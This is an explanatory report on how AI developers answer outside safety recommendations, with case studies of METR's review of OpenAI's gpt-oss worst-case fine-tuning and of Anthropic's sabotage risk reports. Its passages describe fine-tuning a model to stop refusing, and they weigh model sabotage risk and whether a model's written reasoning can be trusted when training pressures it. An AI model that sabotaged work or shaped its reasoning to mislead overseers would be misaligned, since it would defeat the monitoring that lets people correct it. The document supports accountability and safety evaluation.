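# What becomes of AI safety recommendations that developers only partly accept

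## What a safety recommendation is and the ways a developer can answer it

A safety recommendation is a specific change that an outside reviewer asks an organisation to make in order to reduce a risk. In artificial intelligence, the organisation is usually a developer, a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It can also be a public agency that uses or regulates AI. A recommendation differs from a finding, which only states a fact. For example, a reviewer might find that a model explains how to write ransomware to anyone who claims to be a teacher, and recommend that the developer retrain the filter on such requests before release.

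Developers often follow safety recommendations only in part. Sometimes this is evasion, but reviewers can also be wrong about what will work, and a developer that knows its own systems may have an easier way to achieve the same goal. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the reviewer asked for, what the developer did and who checked it.

### Who gives the advice

Many recommendations come from third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence. One is METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models. It tested GPT-5 in partnership with OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's involvement.

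Governments also run testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. National audit offices examine how public agencies buy, use and regulate AI, and advisory panels advise ministries and companies. Some organizations give advice without being asked. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, lists key recommendations for each company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

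Reviewers work in several ways, and the names for them overlap. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or effects. Red teaming is a deliberate search for weaknesses, such as requests that get a model to produce harmful output. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation complies with a standard, policy or procedure. Brundage and colleagues define audits of leading AI developers more strictly, requiring independent experts with secure access to non-public information to check the company's safety claims as well as its practices. They write that no audits meeting this definition existed yet at the end of 2025.

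A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A model card is the equivalent document for a model released alone.

### Three kinds of third-party assessment

What a reviewer can recommend depends on the job the developer has given them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, sorts these jobs by function in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

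*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. The reviewer may re-run important tests, ask whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. Re-running tests is most useful when a model has scored just below a danger threshold.

In *robustness* assessments, the reviewer chooses the methods. These can be open-ended studies of what a model can do, or adversarial tests in which the reviewer attacks the safeguards as a criminal would.

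*Supplementation* means lending the developer skills it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company's staff then run themselves.

Some kinds of outside review produce recommendations that are easier to trace than others. A review of test methods may end, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, in specific requests such as extra test scenarios or a better scoring rubric, and anyone with access can later check whether the scenarios were added. An adversarial tester often reports that an attack works and leaves the fix to the developer, which makes it harder to judge afterwards whether the fix was enough. A specialist who helps to build a test may never write a separate list of recommendations. The Forum's scheme is the developers' own account of outside review, and it lets them choose when outsiders look and how deeply.

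### From scope to follow-up

A recommendation's history starts when the developer and reviewer agree on the scope of the review. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. The deepest access included a version of the model with its safety filters off and another without harmlessness training. A reviewer who sees only the finished product can hardly recommend changes to the training behind it. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually settle such terms in one-off, confidential contracts. A contract may also give the developer publication review, which is the right to see, redact or block the evaluator's report before it is published.

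The reviewer then issues the advice. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to recommend fixes for the problems found, along with stating its scope, conclusions and reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, has a similar provision in version 3.4 (July 2026). Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports are to comment publicly on the quality of the analysis and recommend ways to reduce the risks further.

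Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's response to the auditor go into the final audit record where appropriate, so that readers can see the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Anthropic's policy invites recommendations in its section on external review but does not commit the company to answering them. Some public bodies, by contrast, are legally required to answer their auditors.

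After replying to a recommendation, the developer may or may not act, and someone may verify the result. This follow-up is weak in AI. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments cover a system at a single point in time, and that companies often update their systems without letting evaluators examine them again. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept to its policy, but the policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which the auditing researcher Deb Raji listed the low accountability of the audited party among the obstacles auditors face.

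A change can lapse even after someone has verified it. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, checks for this every five years. For its *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022), CSB staff asked nine organisations about 22 closed recommendations. Eight organisations answered, covering 18 recommendations, of which 15 (83%) were still in effect. Chevron declined to answer about the other four, so the board could confirm only 15 of the 22 (68%). These figures rely on the recipients' own answers. Not every lapse reflects unwillingness to comply, since one recommendation to install fire alarms ended because the plant had closed.

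### The possible answers

Alder, an invented developer, releases one large model and two small ones each year. An evaluator recommends that Alder test every model before release for its usefulness in cyberattacks, with the safeguards switched off, and publish the results in the system card. The table shows seven ways Alder could answer. Its last column gives the nearest label from the *Status Explanation* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and has classified the answers to its recommendations for decades.

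| Answer | What Alder does | Nearest NTSB label |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | Tests all three models with safeguards off and prints the results | Closed, acceptable action |
| Partial adoption | Tests the large model this way and skips the small ones | None |
| Reinterpretation | Tests all three with safeguards *on* and reports the recommendation as done | None; the board would have to judge the substitute |
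| Deferral | Promises to start next spring, when it will have a secure place to run the tests | Open, acceptable response |
| Reasoned refusal | Declines, because government testers already run this test and printed scores would help attackers | Closed, reconsidered, if the board agrees |
| No reply | Nothing | Closed, unacceptable action/no response received |
| Adoption followed by narrowing | Tests all three for a year, then limits the duty to models "significantly more capable" than the last | None |

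The NTSB decides which label applies after reading the recipient's response. In AI, it is often the developer who announces that a recommendation has been met. There are two accounts of what happened to the recommendations from the outside review of gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters OpenAI released for anyone to download.

A developer can do something other than what the reviewer asked without being at fault. The NTSB labels a response an "acceptable alternate action" when the substitute meets the objective of the recommendation. If Alder said openly that it had hired a security firm to run a harder test, the evaluator might well be satisfied. Reinterpretation differs because the developer reports the original request as done. Alder's test with the safeguards on measures whether they hold, but the evaluator wanted to know what the model could do if they failed.

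Refusal can also be a good answer. The NTSB closes a recommendation as "reconsidered" when the recipient persuades the board that the proposed action would not work or might cause other problems. Whether deferral is a good answer depends largely on whether it comes with a date. The CSB accepts a plan only if it includes a written timetable for completion, so a promise to "explore" the cyberattack test, with no date, would fail that standard. The CSB also classes a recommendation as unacceptably answered after 270 days without a response.

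The gaps in the last column matter because much of the advice given to AI developers is partly adopted or narrowed. An official who can choose only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" must give a half-done recommendation one of those labels. Narrowing that happens after the file is closed does not reopen it, which is why the CSB needs its survey. Narrowing is hardest to see when it is also a silent revision, a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

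### How one record gives many implementation rates

The implementation rate is the share of recommendations judged carried out by a stated date. Let *F* be the number carried out in full, *P* the number carried out in part, *w* the credit given for partial work (from 0 to 1), *N* the number issued and *X* the number left out of the count. Then

rate = (*F* + *wP*) / (*N* − *X*).

Suppose the evaluator sends Alder ten recommendations. Alder adopts three in full and three in part, reinterprets one, defers one, refuses one with reasons and never answers the last. Alder counts the reinterpreted recommendation as done, but the evaluator counts it as not done.

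| Who judges | Partial work earns nothing | Partial work earns half | Partial work earns full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | 3/10 = 30% | 4.5/10 = 45% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Alder | 4/10 = 40% | 5.5/10 = 55% | 7/10 = 70% |

Alder can report a higher rate without making a false statement about any single recommendation. If it reports only on the eight recommendations it accepted, leaving out the one it refused and the one it never answered, its rate becomes 7/8, or 88%. A year later, it narrows one of the three practices it had adopted in full. The evaluator's strict rate falls to 20%, but its most generous rate stays at 60% because a narrowed practice still counts as partly adopted.

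Real registers also allow more than one success rate. NTSB (2019) announced the closure of eight recommendations: four with acceptable action, one with an acceptable alternative, one where the recipient did more than the board asked, one with unacceptable action, and one superseded by a newer recommendation. The success rate is 6/8 (75%) if all eight are counted, 6/7 (86%) if the superseded one is excluded, and 5/8 (63%) if all eight are counted but the acceptable alternative is not treated as a success.

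Differences between issue and closure dates also complicate acceptance rates. For 2025, NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports 131 recommendations issued, 67 closed as acceptable and 9 closed as unacceptable. The acceptable share of those 76 closures is 88%. Dividing 67 by 131 gives 51%, but that number means little because many of the closed recommendations were issued in earlier years. For example, two of the recommendations closed in 2019 with acceptable action dated from 2009.

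### Why framework texts serve as evidence

Few AI developers have published a reviewer's recommendations with an answer to each, so research on what happens to outside advice relies heavily on commitments and safety frameworks. Unlike a recommendation, a commitment is a statement in which an organisation binds itself to a practice, whether or not anyone recommended it. Much outside advice ends up in commitments.

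The frameworks started partly as advice. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop the basic idea and pitch it to companies. Outsiders can also prompt small edits. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed to two unclear passages, and Anthropic (2026) reworded both in version 3.1. The new wording defines more exactly the point at which AI is speeding up AI progress, and makes clear that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit.

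Framework texts also leave a public record that outsiders can compare line by line. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments from version to version across 43 framework texts from twelve developers. The texts have some legal weight too. Zhu notes that California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days, and that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office.

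Still, readers cannot tell from a change in the text what caused it. A new sentence about outside testing may come from an evaluator's recommendation, a new law, a competitor's example or the company's own staff. Even wording drafted by an evaluator may not be its advice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) carries a notice that it does not represent METR's recommendations in the absence of regulatory requirements. Refused advice usually leaves no trace in the framework, so a reader cannot tell whether the developer rejected a recommendation for stated reasons, never responded to it, or never received one.

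A developer may also word its answer too vaguely to show what it has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework half marks for involving external auditors because it mentions outside red teams without specifying whether they are independent.

Most importantly, a written commitment doesn't show what a developer does in practice. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed Anthropic's new risk reports and safety roadmaps but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The wording of a commitment can also leave room for dispute, as it did with Google. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a reasoning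 test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson who was asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations replied that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. No independent body was responsible for deciding whether the update had triggered the commitment.

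## OpenAI's open-weight model: seventeen recommendations and two accounts of the outcome

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two downloadable gpt-oss models. Before the release it asked outside experts to criticise its safety testing. METR sent 17 recommendations, and both organisations say OpenAI adopted about half of them. They disagree most about a request that OpenAI explain how it decides that a model is dangerously capable. OpenAI lists it as carried out, but METR considers it only partially addressed.

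### The question under review

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, add filters or switch it off. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the model's weights (its trained parameters). They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on material they choose), which may stop it from refusing harmful requests or make it better at a particular subject. Tests of the model as released can therefore understate the danger.

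OpenAI tried to find the upper limit of the risk by doing what an attacker might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to score as high as possible on biology and hacking tests. The company then tested whether these versions reached "High" capability, a level defined in its safety framework. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

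OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but lower on the others and on the hacking tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

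The outside reviewers assessed the method but did not run the experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this was because worst-case training needs infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. METR therefore had no measurements of its own to compare with OpenAI's. It worked from a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of an older model, o4-mini. But its advice could still influence the work, because OpenAI had the reviewers' recommendations when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

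### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI's guidelines limited the scope to recommendations for additional tests or better *elicitation*, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. Each recommendation also had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included mitigations, which reduce a danger instead of measuring it. METR still suggested one mitigation, at low priority, and does not count it as implemented.

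METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, which was the largest decision. Nobody asked it whether an actor with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker could make the model dangerous. For example, the review would not cover a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively for its own work and then published the result.

OpenAI had asked only for advice it could act on in about three weeks, so a high adoption rate would not have shown that it was open to major changes. The time limit does not fully explain the rejections, since each in-scope recommendation was supposed to fit within it, though OpenAI may not have had time to carry out the whole list.

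METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that included publication review. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to obtain written approval, and the company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

According to METR, the review left its conclusions unchanged but led to one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear danger criteria. OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. There is some reason for this policy, since a company may share rough drafts more freely if reviewers cannot quote them. But the edit removed evidence about the item on which the two accounts now conflict. OpenAI says it edited the paper in response to the request for clear criteria, and readers cannot see what changed.

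### Eight or nine out of seventeen

METR classed six of its recommendations as high-urgency. Its count of what OpenAI carried out, with the totals added, is as follows.

| Category | High-urgency items implemented | All items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluation | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none issued | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
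| **Total** | **5 of 6 (83%)** | **8 of 17 (47%)** |

OpenAI adopted most of the recommendations METR considered urgent and 3 of the other 11, or 27%. It adopted only two of the six new tests METR recommended. Leaving out the recommended mitigation, which the final guidelines did not cover, would raise the overall adoption rate to 8 of 16, or 50%.

METR also reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as incorporated. The difference most likely comes from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR calls partially addressed and leaves out of its eight. This is an inference, because neither has published an outcome for each of the 17.

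METR attributes the figure of nine to the document OpenAI published with the model, but the figure appears in neither OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) nor the release-day version, OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*. Both give only combined totals for METR and two other reviewers, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together, the three submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency.

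Subtracting METR's figures from the pooled ones gives inconsistent results. Taking METR's 17 recommendations from the pooled 22 leaves five for SecureBio and Kang, but taking its six urgent ones from the pooled 12 leaves six urgent ones. OpenAI's totals also imply that it adopted two less urgent recommendations from all reviewers combined, while METR credits it with adopting three from METR's list alone.

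Overlapping advice could explain both mismatches. Suppose that another reviewer also made one of METR's three less urgent recommendations but marked it as urgent, and that OpenAI merged the two. Suppose too that SecureBio and Kang contributed five further items, all urgent, and OpenAI adopted two of them. OpenAI would then have received 22 recommendations and adopted 11, including 9 of METR's 17, and it would have adopted 9 of the 12 urgent ones. Other combinations also fit, and OpenAI may have split recommendations or labelled their urgency differently. Another sign of merging is that the card's appendix describes the 11 adopted recommendations in only ten entries.

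### How each side describes the urgent items

All six of METR's high-urgency requests have a recognisable counterpart in OpenAI's list of implemented recommendations. Several of them involve ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

| METR's request | METR's account of the result | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| More robustness checks on ProtocolQA | OpenAI fixed a version that overestimated performance and re-ran all models | Checked for refusals, added training data and added a similar new test |
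| Fine-tuning on data more like ProtocolQA | OpenAI added synthetic examples of procedures with errors | Tested similar datasets and reported the findings |
| Inference-time scaling plots for biology and hacking | Plots for one evaluation | Plots for both fields |
| The assumed attacker's computing power, skill and data | The paper defines them | Added the wording and left future cost estimates for follow-up |
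| Refusal data before and after fine-tuning | Several graphs and details of the method | Separated refusals from other failures and reported rates before and after |
| Clear criteria for High capability | Partially addressed, with the criteria still unpublished | Clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA |

METR judged these outcomes from the published paper and did not repeat any of the work, so "implemented" means that the paper contains what METR asked for.

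OpenAI's account of the scaling plots is more accurate. An inference-time scaling plot shows how a model's score changes when it gets more attempts or more computing time per question. If the score is still rising at the end of the curve, an attacker with more money could get better results from the model than the test did. Wallace and colleagues include one such plot for biology and others for hacking, which METR's post does not mention. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve the score. In hacking, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

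Even so, the biology plot covers a single multiple-choice test and leaves out ProtocolQA, which METR considered especially important. If METR's request covered all the biology tests, this was only partial adoption. METR counted the recommendation as implemented even though it had noticed only one plot. If it had marked the plots as strictly as it marked the criteria, its total would have been 7 of 17 (41%).

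The attacker assumptions also show that a recommendation can be labelled "implemented" while some of the work remains. METR asked for a clear definition of "low-resource actors", and OpenAI provided one. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget that could reach millions of US dollars. Such a group is low-resource only compared with a company that can build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI left fuller cost estimates for later and gave no date.

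METR and the model card both describe the added training data as a response to the reviewers. The paper instead says that early experiments had shown the model was furthest from expert performance at finding errors in procedures. Both reasons may be true, since a developer can adopt advice it was already inclined to follow. In that case, counting adopted recommendations still credits the reviewer in full. The added data did not bring the model up to the expert level.

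### The missing criteria for High capability

METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High, for example which expert scores the model would have to beat. It also asked OpenAI to justify the criteria and the inclusion of ProtocolQA in them. OpenAI partly answered the last point by telling METR that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

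On the rest, the paper defines High in words and calls the decision a "holistic process" that also takes account of threat models and safeguards. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, under which test results inform the judgement but do not settle it. An outsider can't tell from this which results would have led to a different conclusion.

The model card and the paper contain many expert scores. Comparing them with the fine-tuned model's results shows why the rule for combining the scores matters.

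| Biology test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological risk | Experts, about 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Human average, 40% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Strong individual expert (80th percentile), 63% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers, 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Median expert, 42% | Below |
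| TroubleshootingBench | Strong individual expert (80th percentile), 36.4% | Below |

Without a stated rule for what counts as High, the published scores support different conclusions. Suppose a hypothetical rule classed a model as High if it beat the human score on most of the five tests. The fine-tuned model would count as High with the 63% figure for tacit knowledge, because it passes three tests, but not with the 80% figure, because it passes only two. If the rule required a model to pass every test, it would fall short with either figure. OpenAI may have good reasons for giving most weight to troubleshooting, since a novice who cannot work out why an experiment failed may get no further.

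The labels on the scores are also unsettled. OpenAI calls 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", the closest the card comes to a published cut-off. For ProtocolQA, it gives a second, higher expert score of 54%. The card describes this as the experts' consensus, while the paper describes it as their 80th percentile. The model scored below 54%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect its result, but a later model might beat one kind of expert score and miss the other.

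According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations and thought the release made the world safer on balance. But he estimated a chance of about 25% that people would in hindsight consider the model High under OpenAI's framework. With published criteria, he and OpenAI could at least have argued about the same threshold.

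METR raised the matter again after it saw the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing the standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit them. This was new information, because thresholds set in advance leave a company less freedom than the phrase "holistic process" suggests. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, why it chose them or how it registered them, so outsiders have to take its word that they existed beforehand and did not change.

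Possible reasons to keep such numbers private are that a company might train a model to score just below a public cut-off, and that readers might treat a score on a few proxy tests as a precise measure of danger. But METR was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI could have shown it the thresholds without publishing them. METR suggested a similar compromise, in which a developer shares regular updates to its thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

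### Whether OpenAI has published the thresholds since

In the version of its *Preparedness Framework* that applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI promises "thresholds we can measure". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It says that OpenAI compares test results with "pre-determined" levels of performance, which may indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. The final decision again rests on a holistic judgement of all the evidence. The framework defines its risk tiers in words. The second biological tier, for instance, uses nearly the same language about novices as the 2025 definition of High and gives no test score. OpenAI had earlier given METR a similar assurance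 about levels fixed in advance. It had now done so publicly, in a document with legal standing, but still without stating the levels.

OpenAI followed the same pattern in August 2026 when it assessed a model's hacking skills. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model, called Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High. It described Critical in words and cited internal evaluations and expert assessments, but gave no cut-off. Treating an uncertain case as dangerous is cautious and makes an exact cut-off less important, but OpenAI still decides how much doubt is enough. Later that month the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

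OpenAI's newer system cards are more explicit about which tests it uses for each level. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests behind its High and Critical assessments in biology. This partly meets METR's request, which covered both the choice of tests and the results that would count.

The line between High and lower capability also matters less now for OpenAI's strongest models. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The line matters most for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which was close enough to it to need a worst-case study and which OpenAI could not withdraw after release.

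### The three refusals OpenAI explained

In the second appendix of the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three recommendations that reviewers had labelled high-urgency, but doesn't say who made them. They probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because METR says that OpenAI at least partially addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply best-of-N scaffolding, software that has a model produce several answers and keeps the best one, to all its evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had done some of these experiments elsewhere and expected little benefit from repeating every test.

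For hacking, the evidence supports this. Wallace and colleagues tried several extra methods, including a version of best-of-N, and none raised scores by more than four percentage points. The comparison model, o3, was well below High in that field, so a gain of this size would not have changed the conclusion. The reply is weaker for biology, where the model was closer to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues report voting on one multiple-choice test, but that method does not carry over directly to ProtocolQA, where the model writes its answers freely. They also list as a limitation that better scaffolding might raise performance. OpenAI had good grounds to skip some of the re-runs, but it should have re-run ProtocolQA.

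This refusal is a partial adoption, because the same appendix lists "enhanced agent scaffolding" among the implemented recommendations, based on the hacking experiments. Similar requests count once as a success and once as a refusal because of how OpenAI divided up the advice.

Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the assessment because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of the release.

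Keeping an imperfect test can be sensible if nothing better measures the same skill, but the effect on safety here depends on the unpublished rule for counting a model as High. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA. If a model must beat the experts on every test, then ProtocolQA alone kept o3 from counting as High, and keeping the test makes that label harder to reach. If a strong result on any one test is enough, keeping ProtocolQA can only make the label easier to reach.

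OpenAI addressed the reviewer's underlying worry in another way, by adding TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions on 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online, written by scientists who had used them. The fine-tuned model also scored below the expert threshold on this test, so OpenAI's conclusion did not rest on ProtocolQA alone. On balance, OpenAI's refusal was reasonable and its substitute was useful. Both tests still appear in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

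**Combining open and closed models.** The remaining proposal concerned people who can use both kinds of model. A closed model may be more capable but refuse a dangerous question, which an open model might then answer. The reviewer suggested scoring the closed model's refusals as zero, then calculating a combined score with the open model's answers in their place. OpenAI objected that, with one exception, closed models had not refused on its tests, because most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

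The objection is correct for those tests. If the closed model answers every question, the combined score equals the closed model's own score, whatever the open model can do. But the exception weakens the case for dropping the idea altogether. On the long-form questions about biological risk, OpenAI's released models score about zero because they refuse, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scores above the experts, so OpenAI could have made the calculation for that test. Its reply also points to a limit of the whole study. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tests are benign proxies, which can show little about how an attacker would combine models on a harmful task.

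Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, praised the company for sharing which recommendations it had and had not adopted, although he did not always follow its reasoning. OpenAI did not adopt 11 of the 22 recommendations, and its public explanation covers only the three urgent ones. The other eight have no published reason or description. OpenAI later wrote that it had given reasons for the items it did not adopt, and METR confirms that it received them. METR's post describes only its six urgent recommendations, so readers cannot tell from either account which four of METR's six proposed tests OpenAI turned down.

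## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: what changed between versions

Anthropic has let METR publish comparisons between draft and revised text, which OpenAI would not allow for the draft and final versions of its gpt-oss paper. In spring 2026 METR published two reviews of each of two Anthropic documents, one covering the text METR received and the other covering the text as Anthropic had revised it, or as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. If an objection appears only in the earlier review, METR's advice probably changed something.

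Most changes were to the wording. METR's main complaints about the evidence remained, including its criticism of a survey of 16 employees that Anthropic used to judge how close its model was to automating research.

### What a risk report is

A risk report is Anthropic's account of how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is the first under version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Unlike a system card, it covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. It rates four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production.

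*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company avoided the more common term "safety case" because it might imply that Anthropic had reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance. A risk report only gives the company's estimate of the risk, so reviewers have no threshold to check it against. METR instead assesses whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR agrees with each claim.

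METR grades its objections by how much they affect a report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reports it reviewed.

If METR reviewed only the final text, readers would miss much of METR's influence. The review would not mention problems the developer fixed before publication, so the draft would seem to have been good all along. The table counts METR's open objections before and after revision. It excludes objections METR withdrew after Anthropic replied privately.

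| Report | Before revision | After revision | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Agrees with the conclusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Agrees with the conclusion |
| Automated R&D section, February 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Agrees with the conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate |

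These totals are a poor measure of how receptive Anthropic was. A minor issue fixed by adding a missing word counts the same as one fixed by rewriting an argument. Anthropic also had about ten weeks to revise the pilot report and three for the Opus 4.6 report. The "after" figures for automated R&D assume revisions that it had not yet published.

### The pilot report and a mistaken answer about training

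Anthropic gave METR a draft of its first risk report in August 2025 and finished the text in October. The report covered sabotage, the danger that a model acting on its own does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed.

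METR published one review of the pilot, so its earlier objections are recorded only as two totals in a footnote. The number of open issues fell from 23 to 12. Anthropic resolved more than 11 issues, because some of the remaining 12 were new, but the footnote does not list the ones that were closed. The three significant issues that remained were about how far Anthropic could trust its tests of the model's goals, how much it could infer from the model's written reasoning, and how it had judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage.

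Bowman and colleagues write that they largely agree with METR and with a separate internal review, but don't endorse every concern. They think more time would have settled some of the disagreements. Their announcement doesn't list the concerns they reject, so readers can't tell which objections Anthropic disputed and which it accepted but had not dealt with.

Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR recommended that it summarise this evidence for the public. As a compromise, Anthropic disclosed in the final report that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used in training, but kept the estimate itself private. METR thought this appropriate, though it could not verify the estimate.

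The pilot's clearest effect on Anthropic's practice came from METR's questions about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic used this reasoning as evidence about the model's behaviour, but it may become a less reliable guide if training rewards or penalises what the model writes there. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

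Anthropic (2025) acknowledges "internal miscommunications" on the subject, which became clear only through METR's questions, and says that working with METR helped speed up some changes in its practices. The company had moved away from this kind of training pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but had no strict policy against it. METR, which had originally proposed avoiding unnecessary pressure, called the company's steps in that direction promising.

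Both organisations give the same account, and Anthropic had little reason to invent one that embarrassed it. But the company credits METR only with hastening the change, so it might have made the change eventually without METR. An implementation rate would understate METR's contribution here, because the mistake came to light through a follow-up question, which would not appear in a list of recommendations.

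METR had few ways to catch other mistaken answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies to the checklist, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. METR had completed one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't confirm much about a large company's training methods.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

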